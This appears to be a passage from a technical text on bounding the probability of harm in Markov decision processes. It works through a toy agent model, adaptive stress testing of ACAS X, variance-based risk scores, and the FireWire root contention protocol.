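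Departures may be more common in states that the agent seldom visits. About one choice in eleven is made in *fault*, so the log contains only about 27 such choices. Taken alone, these support a limit no lower than 0.105 on departures in *fault*. With separate limits for the two states, the bound on harm rises to about 0.016.

Departures may also cluster. Suppose an attacker controls every choice in one job out of ten and none in the others. About 11.4 per cent of all choices are then departures, and the equations with ε = 0.114 give a probability of harm of 0.022. The true probability is 0.9 × 1/91 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.030. The equations give too low a figure because they assume that the chance of a departure is at most ε after every history, but here the first departure in a job makes the next one certain.

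Clustering matters most when harm requires many departures. In the earlier example with 20 safety checks, harm occurs only if the agent skips them all. If the agent normally performs every check and ε is 0.1, the computed probability of harm is 10^-20. A one-in-a-million chance that a software error disables all the checks in a job would make harm 10^14 times as likely.

Finally, conditions may change, as they did for KataGo when it faced an opponent trained to beat it. An estimate of ε is reliable only if future situations resemble those in the log, and an opponent has a reason to make them different.

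### A guarantee for every outcome and a good average

If the environment usually behaves in a known way, a designer can optimise for that behaviour and still demand a guarantee in case it changes. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, call this *beyond worst-case synthesis*. They use two models of the same environment. In one, the environment is an opponent that may choose any available move. In the other, it moves at random with known probabilities, perhaps estimated from observation. For a payoff where higher is better, the controller's strategy has to satisfy two conditions:

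- every possible outcome against every strategy of the opponent has a payoff above μ
- the expected payoff against the random environment is above ν.

In one example, a commuter must reach work within 60 minutes and wants the journey to be short on average. The car takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than 60 in heavy traffic. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. A third strategy is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and take the bicycle. This strategy takes at most 58 minutes and about 37.45 on average. It guarantees arrival within the limit but averages about 4.5 minutes longer than the car, and it requires the commuter to remember how many delays have occurred.

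If trains are delayed more often than the random model predicts, the average gets worse but the 58-minute limit still holds. The guarantee depends on the list of possible moves, so Bruyère and colleagues allow moves that have probability 0 in the random model. A model of usual behaviour may omit actions that only a hostile environment would take.

The algorithm for such journeys first makes the elapsed time part of each state. It then removes every choice after which the opponent could force a late arrival, and minimises the average time over the remaining choices. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) point out in *Expectations or Guarantees?* that the problem is NP-hard, although the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the value of the time limit.

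When the payoff is a long-run average, no deadline limits the search, and the controller can alternate between two strategies. First subtract μ from every reward, so that the guarantee becomes a positive long-run average. The controller then repeats the following steps:

1. Follow the strategy with the best expected payoff for K steps and add up the rewards.
2. If the sum is positive, return to step 1.
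3. Otherwise, follow the strategy with the best worst case for L steps to make up the loss, then return to step 1.

Suppose the first strategy can lose at most 3 per step, and the second gains at least 1 per step. After K = 100 steps of the first, just over 300 steps of the second are enough to recover any loss. As K grows, the probability of having to recover falls exponentially, while L, the number of recovery steps, only needs to grow polynomially. Bruyère and colleagues conclude that the controller can meet the guarantee with an expected payoff as close as desired to its unrestricted maximum. This holds only in parts of the model where the controller can stay and still meet the guarantee. If the most profitable part lacks this property, the controller has to avoid it and accept a lower average.

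A guarantee that holds for every outcome is stricter than one that holds with probability 1. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) treats the two as separate synthesis problems. For example, a commuter who keeps trying a train that runs on time with probability 0.9 will, with probability 1, eventually travel, but one possible outcome is that the train is late every time.

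Every strategy for the automated agent has at least a 1/91 chance of causing harm, so the agent can meet neither kind of guarantee against it. Its owner could still limit the probability of harm against an opponent and minimise the average time in the usual environment. Suppose *careful* takes 10 minutes and *fast* takes 4. The owner controls only the choice in *working*, and someone else usually chooses *repair* in *fault* but might choose *continue*. If the threshold for the probability of harm is 0.1, always choosing *fast* is too dangerous, because an opponent can then cause harm with probability 0.2. Always choosing *careful* stays within the threshold but takes about 11 minutes on average.

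A better strategy chooses *fast* with probability 1/3 on the first visit to *working* and always chooses it after a repair. If the opponent chooses *continue* after the first fault, the probability of harm from *working* is (2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.1. Choosing *repair* first is worse for the opponent, because the probability of harm from *fault* is then at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, compared with 0.5 under *continue*. The strategy takes about 9.1 minutes on average in the usual environment.

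### Limits on the tail of outcomes

An average can hide rare but severe losses even when the strategy is known. Suppose harm is a loss of 100 and every other outcome is a loss of 0. The following table compares three measures for the agent's four memoryless deterministic strategies.

| Strategy | Average loss | 95 per cent quantile | Average over worst 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *careful*, *repair* | 1.1 | 0 | 22 |
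| *careful*, *continue* | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| *fast*, *repair* | 6.25 | 100 | 100 |
| *fast*, *continue* | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The 95 per cent *quantile*, or value-at-risk, is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most 0.05. It does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are, and it is 0 for both strategies that choose *careful*. *Conditional value-at-risk*, in the last column, is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Under *careful* and *repair*, harm has probability 1/91, so it makes up about 22 per cent of this tail. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) applies the measure to MDPs.

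Each row describes the risk from chance under one known strategy and puts no limit on the outcomes if the agent follows a different one. An owner who expects *careful* and *repair* will compute an average of 22 over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, but if the agent chooses *continue*, the correct figure is 100.

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, distinguish quantiles that hold under all strategies from those that hold under some strategy. With probability 0.95, the agent's loss is at most 100 under all strategies and at most 0 under some. Assigning probabilities to the strategies would combine uncertainty about the strategy with uncertainty about random outcomes in a single distribution, but that distribution would depend on the probabilities assigned.

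Another way to discourage risk is to subtract a penalty for variance from the expected reward, but this can lead an agent to refuse extra reward. Suppose the average reward is 10, and a rare run with probability p has already earned 100. Earning one more unit in that run raises the expected reward by p and the variance by about 180p. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of variance, it grows by about 18p, so the agent does better by refusing the extra unit. Baier and colleagues show that counting only deviations below the average does not fully remove this problem. Penalising only outcomes below a fixed threshold removes it, and so does replacing variance with the average absolute deviation, provided the penalty is small enough.

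### Learning a strategy under a chance constraint

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total cost C of a run exceeds a budget d:

P(C > d) ≤ p.

A chance constraint requires the cost to exceed a budget d with probability at most p. A limit on the expected cost is often easier to handle, but it guarantees something different. If a strategy costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is 1, yet it exceeds a budget of 1 in one run out of ten. Limiting the expected cost to p × d does guarantee the chance constraint, by Markov's inequality, but is often too strict. With d = 0.3 and p = 0.15, the limit is 0.045, which rules out a strategy that always costs 0.25 even though it never exceeds the budget.

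Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, show how to learn a strategy that satisfies the constraint itself when the transition probabilities are unknown. They add the remaining budget b and the time h to the state. If a strategy chooses action a in state s, the probability q of exceeding the budget satisfies

q(s, b, h) = Σ_t P(t | s, a) × q(t, b − cost of a in s, h + 1),

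and q is 1 once the budget is negative. To keep the table finite, the program rounds costs up and the initial budget down, so rounding can only overstate the probability of a violation. It also stops after a fixed number of steps and reserves part of the budget for later costs, which count for less and less.

The program estimates each action's outcome probabilities from samples and surrounds each estimate with a set of plausible values. At every step, it uses the values in the set that make a violation most likely. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the resulting bounds hold for every strategy in the class, even one that the program selects after seeing the data. The program therefore needs no new samples to check each candidate strategy.

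How many samples this takes depends on the numbers of states S and actions A, on the acceptable loss of reward e, and on a safety margin m. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total is

S × A × (1 / ((1 − γ)³e²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)m²)),

where γ is the factor by which rewards and costs lose weight at each step. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better in general. The comparison is with the best strategy whose probability of a violation, after rounding, stays at least m below the limit. Halving m therefore quadruples the second term.

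They tested the method on a simulated power network with a battery, where the total overload was allowed to exceed its limit with probability at most 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the method returned a strategy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted strategy every time. A method based on expected cost returned no strategy in any test with up to 10,000 samples. Even with the true probabilities, its best return was 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the chance constraint. That difference is only about 0.2 per cent, so the clearer advantage in this test was the smaller number of samples.

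The sample bound assumes that each action has a limited number of possible outcomes and that a solver can find the best strategy that passes the check, which may take a very long time. The learner must also be able to sample any action in any state, which usually requires a simulator. The guarantee covers only the strategy that the program returns, so if the agent later departs from it, the probability of a violation can exceed p.

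### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. An adversary chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind or other vehicles' movements, but unlikely disturbances reduce its reward. The maximising strategy behind Pmax, by contrast, can make any choice without penalty.

Take the automated agent that, according to its logs, chooses *fast* with probability 0.3 and *continue* with probability 0.2. If the search treats these choices as disturbances, it compares paths such as the following:

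| Path to *harm* | Probability |
|---|---|
| *careful*, *repair* | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0056 |
| *careful*, *continue* | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.007 |
| *fast*, *repair* | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0096 |
| *fast*, *continue* | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.012 |

Paths with additional successful repairs are less likely, so the search should return *fast* followed by *continue*. This path accounts for about 30 per cent of the total probability of harm, which is 0.040.

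In Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the adversary is a reinforcement learning agent with three kinds of reward:

- a fixed reward if the run ends in failure
- a penalty if it ends without failure, which grows with the distance by which the system avoided one
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability.

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing path has the highest reward among failing paths. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure, because paths that come closer to failure score higher.

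The method needs no access to the system's internal state. The search chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and can return to an earlier point by replaying them. It builds a tree of seed sequences and runs more simulations on promising branches.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled the pilots' manoeuvres, using probabilities from a model based on radar data. Pilots always obeyed the system's instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one.

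The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time. In some cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the instruction to climb or descend brought them closer together. In others, three aircraft received conflicting messages because the system coordinated them in pairs, and all three then followed the same vertical instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search can find real design faults.

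The 18 per cent is not a collision rate, because Lee and colleagues started the encounters in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause one. Many of the failures it found were also extremely unlikely, such as those where a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.00017.

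The same approach can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. This agrees with other simulations in which ACAS X was safer overall. The comparison also showed where ACAS X was weaker. For example, it sometimes issued warnings too late when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to maritime systems.

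Finding a failure this way shows that the simulated system can fail, but finding none puts no upper limit on the probability of failure. The search found no near-collision in the other 82 encounters between two aircraft, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. The search approaches the best path as the number of simulations grows, but it gives no bound on how far from that path it still is after 2,000 simulations.

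Even a perfect search would not give an upper limit, because it finds only the most likely path. In the earlier counterexample, many paths with probabilities of at most 0.006 added up to 0.6. The result also depends on which disturbances the simulator includes. Lee and colleagues assumed that sensors had no noise and that pilots always eventually obeyed, so their search could not find a near-collision caused by a faulty sensor or by a pilot who ignored the warning.

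## Telling an informative bound from an uninformative one

Unlike a search for failures, Pmax puts an upper limit on the probability of harm. This limit is useful to an evaluator if it settles the decision at hand, which depends on where the safety threshold ν lies:

- If ν ≥ Pmax, every strategy meets the threshold.
- If ν < Pmin, no strategy meets it.
- If Pmin ≤ ν < Pmax, some strategies meet it and others do not.

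### Three thresholds for one agent

For the automated agent, Pmin is 1/91 (about 0.011) and Pmax is 0.2.

With ν = 0.25, every strategy is safe, so the evaluator needs no evidence about how the agent chooses and can concentrate on checking the model. One useful check is to find how far off a probability could be before the verdict changes. Pmax would still be no higher than 0.25 if *fast* led to a fault with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, or if *continue* led to harm with probability 0.625 instead of 0.5. But the verdict would be reversed if the model had left out an action such as *skip*, which has a 0.3 chance of harm.

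With ν = 0.005, no strategy is safe. More training or a shield cannot help, because both only select among the agent's existing strategies. The owner has to change the system itself, accept more risk or not use the agent. For example, reducing either the chance of a fault under *careful* from 0.1 to 0.047 or the chance of harm during a repair from 0.1 to 0.045 would bring Pmin just below 0.005. Even then, the agent would have to choose *careful* and *repair* almost every time.

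With ν = 0.1, the answer depends on the strategy. The evaluator should first find out who or what makes the choices. An owner who controls them can install a safe strategy, and an owner who does not trust the agent can block actions or use a shield. If neither is possible, the evaluator needs evidence about the agent's behaviour, and the model shows which evidence matters. An agent that always chooses *careful* is safe whatever it does after a fault. If it always chooses *fast*, and chooses *continue* after a fault with probability q, its probability of harm is

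(0.04 + 0.16q) / (0.64 + 0.36q),

which stays within 0.1 as long as q is at most about 0.19. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often a fast agent continues after a fault.

Pmin and Pmax are informative if the threshold falls outside the range between them, however wide that range is. For a threshold of 0.1, a range from 0 to 0.08 is informative, but the much narrower range from 0.099 to 0.101 is not. The threshold also determines how precisely a tool must compute Pmin and Pmax. Six rounds of interval iteration placed the agent's Pmin between 0.010981 and 0.011305, which is precise enough for a threshold of 0.005 but not for one of 0.011.

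### Longer use and the choice of unit

Suppose the agent does n jobs, and chance events in one job are independent of those in the others. The probability of at least one harm then lies between 1 − (1 − Pmin)^n and 1 − (1 − Pmax)^n. These limits hold even if the agent changes its strategy in response to earlier jobs, because each new job still has a probability of harm between Pmin and Pmax.

| Jobs | At least one harm, minimum to maximum | Expected number of harms |
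|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 to 0.2 | 0.011 to 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.105 to 0.893 | 0.11 to 2 |
| 100 | 0.67 to nearly 1 | 1.1 to 20 |
| 1,000 | nearly 1 | 11 to 200 |

With a threshold of 0.1, some strategies are safe for one job, but none is safe for ten. A strategy can do at most nine jobs within this threshold, with a probability of harm of about 0.095.

After 1,000 jobs, the probability of at least one harm is almost the same under the safest strategy as under the most harmful one. The expected number of harms is still about eighteen times as high under the most harmful strategy, so it is the better measure for long use if the agent keeps working after a harm and every harm counts.

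An owner can set a limit per job, per unit of time or for the whole lifetime of the system. A limit per job is the easiest to check because the model only has to cover one job. But it doesn't limit the number of jobs, and a developer can meet it by splitting the work into smaller jobs. If a job is split into two halves that each have a 0.06 chance of causing harm, both halves meet a limit of 0.1, although together they cause harm with probability 0.116.

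A limit per hour also depends on how fast the agent works. Suppose again that *careful* takes 10 minutes, *fast* takes 4, and the other actions take no time, and that the agent starts each new job as soon as the last one ends.

| Strategy | Harm per job | Jobs per hour | Expected harms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *careful*, *repair* | 0.011 | 5.5 | 0.06 |
| *careful*, *continue* | 0.05 | 6 | 0.3 |
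| *fast*, *repair* | 0.0625 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| *fast*, *continue* | 0.2 | 15 | 3 |

The most harmful strategy now does fifty times as much harm as the safest one. *Fast* with *repair* is only a quarter more harmful per job than *careful* with *continue*, but twice as harmful per hour. The comparison per job is relevant if the amount of work is fixed, and the comparison per hour if the agent runs all day.

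A lifetime limit covers all the harm the owner wants to avoid, but it requires much smaller probabilities for each job. To keep the chance of any harm in 1,000 jobs below 0.1, it is enough to keep each job's chance below 0.0001, because the probability of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities, even if the jobs are not independent. The agent's Pmin is about 110 times too high. The owner must also know the number of jobs in advance, because using the system for longer invalidates the calculation.

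### Demonic variance and the non-determinism score

Pmin and Pmax describe the probability of a single event. For a quantity such as cost or processing time, an analyst may also want to know how much results can vary between runs and how much of that variation comes from choices rather than chance. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (Piribauer, 2024) proposes a measure for this.

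The ordinary variance of a quantity X is half the expected squared difference between two independent runs under the same strategy. For the *demonic variance*, each run may follow its own strategy, and the pair of strategies makes the difference as large as possible:

demonic variance = sup over σ₁ and σ₂ of ½ × E((X₁ − X₂)²).

Here X₁ and X₂ are the values of X in the two runs. Piribauer proves that the demonic variance is between one and two times the maximal variance, which is the largest variance under any single strategy. The *non-determinism score* places it within this range:

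score = (demonic variance − maximal variance) / maximal variance.

The score is 0 if the model has no choices or if every strategy has the same expected value. It is 1 if the model has no chance events and the choices can change the result. A model with chance events can also have a score of 1, but then some strategies make the result almost certain to be close to the lowest expected value, and others make it almost certain to be close to the highest.

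Piribauer's example is a communication protocol that runs on different hardware at different nodes of a network. The hardware determines which of α, β and γ is chosen, and this choice determines the distribution of the processing time, which is between 0 and 4. The expected time is 1 under α and 3 under γ. Under β, the time is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the variance is 4, the largest possible in this range.

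Piribauer compares two versions of the protocol that agree on all of this, so expected times and maximal variances alone give no reason to prefer either. In the first, the time under α is 0 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, and under γ these probabilities are reversed. If one node uses α and another uses γ, their times differ by 4 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 10/16. The demonic variance is ½ × 10/16 × 16 = 5, and the score is 0.25. In the second, α and γ spread the times less widely, so no pair of strategies gives a demonic variance above 4, and the score is 0. Piribauer prefers the second version because large differences between nodes require buffering and increase the risk of losing packets.

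The demonic variance also limits how often two runs can be far apart. Piribauer shows that, under any two strategies, the runs differ by at least k times the square root of the demonic variance with probability at most 2/k². For a difference of 4, this limit is 10/16 for the first version of the protocol and 1/2 for the second. Both versions can reach their limit, the first with α and γ, and the second with β at both nodes.

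The score is much less useful for a yes-or-no harm. Let X be 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and let the two runs have probabilities of harm p and q. Exactly one of them ends in harm with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), so half the expected squared difference is

½ × (p + q − 2pq).

If Pmax is at most 0.5, then 1 − 2q is never negative, so raising p never lowers this value, and the same is true of q. The value is therefore largest when both runs follow the most harmful strategy, and it then equals Pmax × (1 − Pmax). This is also the maximal variance, so the score is 0, however small Pmin is. For one job, the automated agent scores 0, as does an agent that can only choose *fast* and *continue*.

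By symmetry, the score is also 0 if Pmin is at least 0.5. If 0.5 lies between Pmin and Pmax, a strategy can randomise to make harm exactly as likely as not, so the maximal variance is 0.25. The same calculation then gives

score = (1 − 2 × Pmin) × (2 × Pmax − 1).

The agent's score is about 0.62 for the event of at least one harm in ten jobs. For a hundred jobs, the score is 0 again because Pmin is about 0.67. A low score therefore does not mean the choice of strategy is unimportant for safety, so an evaluator should report Pmin and Pmax themselves.

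For quantities such as costs and delays, Piribauer suggests computing the score from different starting states to find the parts of a system where choices have the most influence. If the quantity depends only on the final state, a program can compute the maximal variance in polynomial time. Whether this is possible for the demonic variance is an open question. For rewards that add up during a run, Piribauer's algorithm for the maximal variance takes exponential time, and computing the demonic variance requires solving an optimisation problem of exponential size.

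### Inspecting the most harmful strategy

When ν lies between the extremes, the evaluator can examine the memoryless deterministic strategy that attains Pmax. This strategy assigns one action to each state, and in a large model most of these choices have little effect on the result.

The evaluator can find the decisive choices by calculating how much the probability of harm would fall if the system made the second most harmful choice once and then returned to the worst strategy. The results for the agent are as follows.

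| State | Probability of reaching it | Harm after the worst choice | Harm after the alternative | Fall in overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *working* | 1 | *fast*: 0.2 | *careful*: 0.05 | 0.15 |
| *fault* | 0.4 | *continue*: 0.5 | *repair*: 0.28 | 0.088 |

The last column is the difference between the two actions multiplied by the probability of reaching the state. Sorting the states by this number gives a short list to inspect. A fall of 0 means that the worst strategy never reaches the state or that another action there is equally harmful. In either case, ruling out that choice alone would leave Pmax unchanged.

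For each decisive choice, the evaluator asks whether the real system could make it, given what it can observe, how long it can wait and which details the model leaves out. If it could, the system has a real weakness, and the owner should fix it or add a shield. If it could not, the evaluator restricts the strategies or refines the model, and must then compute Pmax again because another strategy may be almost as harmful and also realistic.

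The procedure is biased toward passing the system, because evaluators have a reason to question a strategy when Pmax is above the threshold but little reason to question the model when Pmax is below it. Restricting strategies can never raise Pmax, so an evaluator who keeps adding restrictions until the system passes may approve an unsafe system. Reporting the original and restricted maximums together, with the assumption behind each restriction, lets others judge whether this has happened. Evaluators should also search as hard for actions missing from the model as they do for strategies to exclude.

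### FireWire root contention

The FireWire standard, IEEE 1394, connects multimedia devices that users can plug in or remove at any time. After each change, the devices elect a leader by sending each other "be my parent" requests. Sometimes two devices send each other this request at once, which is called root contention. Each device then randomly chooses a short wait (760 to 850 nanoseconds) or a long one (1,590 to 1,670 nanoseconds) before sending its request again. If the choices differ, the device with the shorter wait sends its request first and the other becomes the leader. If the choices match, the requests may collide again, and the devices then have to choose again.

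Kwiatkowska, Norman and Sproston, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Deadline Properties in the IEEE 1394 FireWire Root Contention Protocol*, asked how likely the devices are to elect a leader before a deadline. The protocol's coin tosses have known probabilities, but the exact waiting times and message transmission times are non-deterministic within their limits. Electing a leader is the desired outcome, so the worst case is the minimum probability, Pmin.

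The following minimum values come from PRISM's *IEEE 1394 FireWire Root Contention Protocol*. The short wire delays messages by up to 30 nanoseconds, slightly more than the standard allows. The long wire delays them by up to 360 nanoseconds, close to the limit beyond which the protocol may fail.

| Deadline (nanoseconds) | Pmin, short wire | Pmin, long wire |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
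| 4,000 | 0.781 | 0.625 |
| 6,000 | 0.932 | 0.852 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| 100,000 | 0.999996 | 0.999996 |

PRISM's results do not include the maximum probability, Pmax, which is not needed for a lower limit on success. But Pmax follows from the timing rules of the smaller of the analysts' two models. Whatever the coins show, that model allows an election after 1,560 nanoseconds with the short wire and 1,230 with the long one, so Pmax is 1 at every deadline in the table.

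With the long wire and a deadline of 2,000 nanoseconds, the range from 0 to 1 is uninformative. The first round can take up to 360 + 1,670 = 2,030 nanoseconds, so a strategy can delay any election until just after the deadline. With a deadline slightly above 2,030 nanoseconds, Pmin would be 0.5. The result therefore reflects the chosen deadline and is not by itself evidence of a faulty protocol.

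The other values show what the worst strategy does. It always uses the longest permitted delays and makes the devices start over whenever the coins agree. With the short wire, a round then takes 880 nanoseconds if both coins choose the short wait and 1,700 otherwise. Within 4,000 nanoseconds, the devices elect a leader in four cases:

- the coins differ in the first round: 0.5
- both waits are short in the first round, and the coins differ in the second: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125
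- both waits are long in the first round, and the coins differ in the second: 0.125
- both waits are short in the first two rounds, and the coins differ in the third: 0.0625 × 0.5 = 0.03125

The total is 0.78125, which equals the computed minimum. Two slow devices that comply with the standard could plausibly behave this way, so there is little reason to dismiss the bound as unrealistic.

With the short wire, the gap between Pmin and Pmax falls from 0.5 at 2,000 nanoseconds to 0.01 at 10,000, so timing strongly affects whether the first round succeeds but hardly affects whether the devices elect a leader within a few rounds. The analysts also verified that the devices eventually elect a leader with probability 1, whatever the timing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of requiring the devices to elect a leader within 100,000 nanoseconds with probability at least 0.99, and every strategy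 in the model meets this requirement. With a deadline of 10,000 nanoseconds, the short wire would narrowly miss it in the worst case, with a probability of 0.98997.

They also considered whether their simplifications had made the worst case too pessimistic. They excluded strategies that stop time, since no real system can do this. Such a strategy could choose a delay of zero forever, so that the devices never elect a leader. The smaller model merges the two devices and two wires of the full model into a single component, and may allow additional behaviour. They showed that it can reproduce every strategy of the full model, so its minimum is a safe lower bound. The two models gave the same probabilities for several deadlines, and they said this suggests that the smaller model omits nothing relevant. With the long wire and a deadline of 10,000 nanoseconds, the full model has about 172 million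 states and the smaller one has 686,333.

The worst-case analysis also led to a possible improvement. *Markov decision processes* (2010), a set of lecture slides from the VTSA Summer School, reports that a biased coin reduces the maximum expected time to elect a leader. With a bias towards the short wait, the coins agree more often, so more rounds fail, but the failed rounds are shorter. With the round times above, a fair coin gives a maximum expected time of 2,990 nanoseconds. A coin that chooses the short wait with probability 0.58 gives about 2,923 nanoseconds, roughly 2 per cent less.

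### Extremes too far apart to guide a choice

In a case study of a hard disk's power manager, Forejt and colleagues computed the minimum and maximum energy use, queue length and number of lost requests. These bounds were correct but too far apart to identify a good design. The power manager decides when the disk should be active, which takes 2.5 watts, and when it should sleep, which takes 0.1 watts. A sleeping disk needs about six seconds to wake up, and requests that arrive when the queue is full are lost.

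Forejt and colleagues then extracted the strategies behind these values. The manager that performs best and uses the most energy keeps the disk active all the time. A manager could save the most energy by leaving the disk asleep and ignoring every request, so they required the disk to wake up when the queue is full. Even with this restriction, the strategy that saves the most energy was to let the disk sleep whenever possible. A designer who wants a compromise between performance and energy use learns little from either extreme.

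Forejt and colleagues therefore minimised the expected energy use instead, subject to limits on performance. With an average queue length of at most 0.9 and at most 100 expected lost requests, the minimum was 1,874.6. Tightening the limits to 0.8 and 80 raised it by about 14 per cent, to 2,134.5. A designer can use these figures to see how much more energy better performance requires.

This approach works because the designer controls the choices, so the gap between the extremes represents room for improvement. In FireWire, the gap represents uncertainty because no single designer controls the exact delays in every device.
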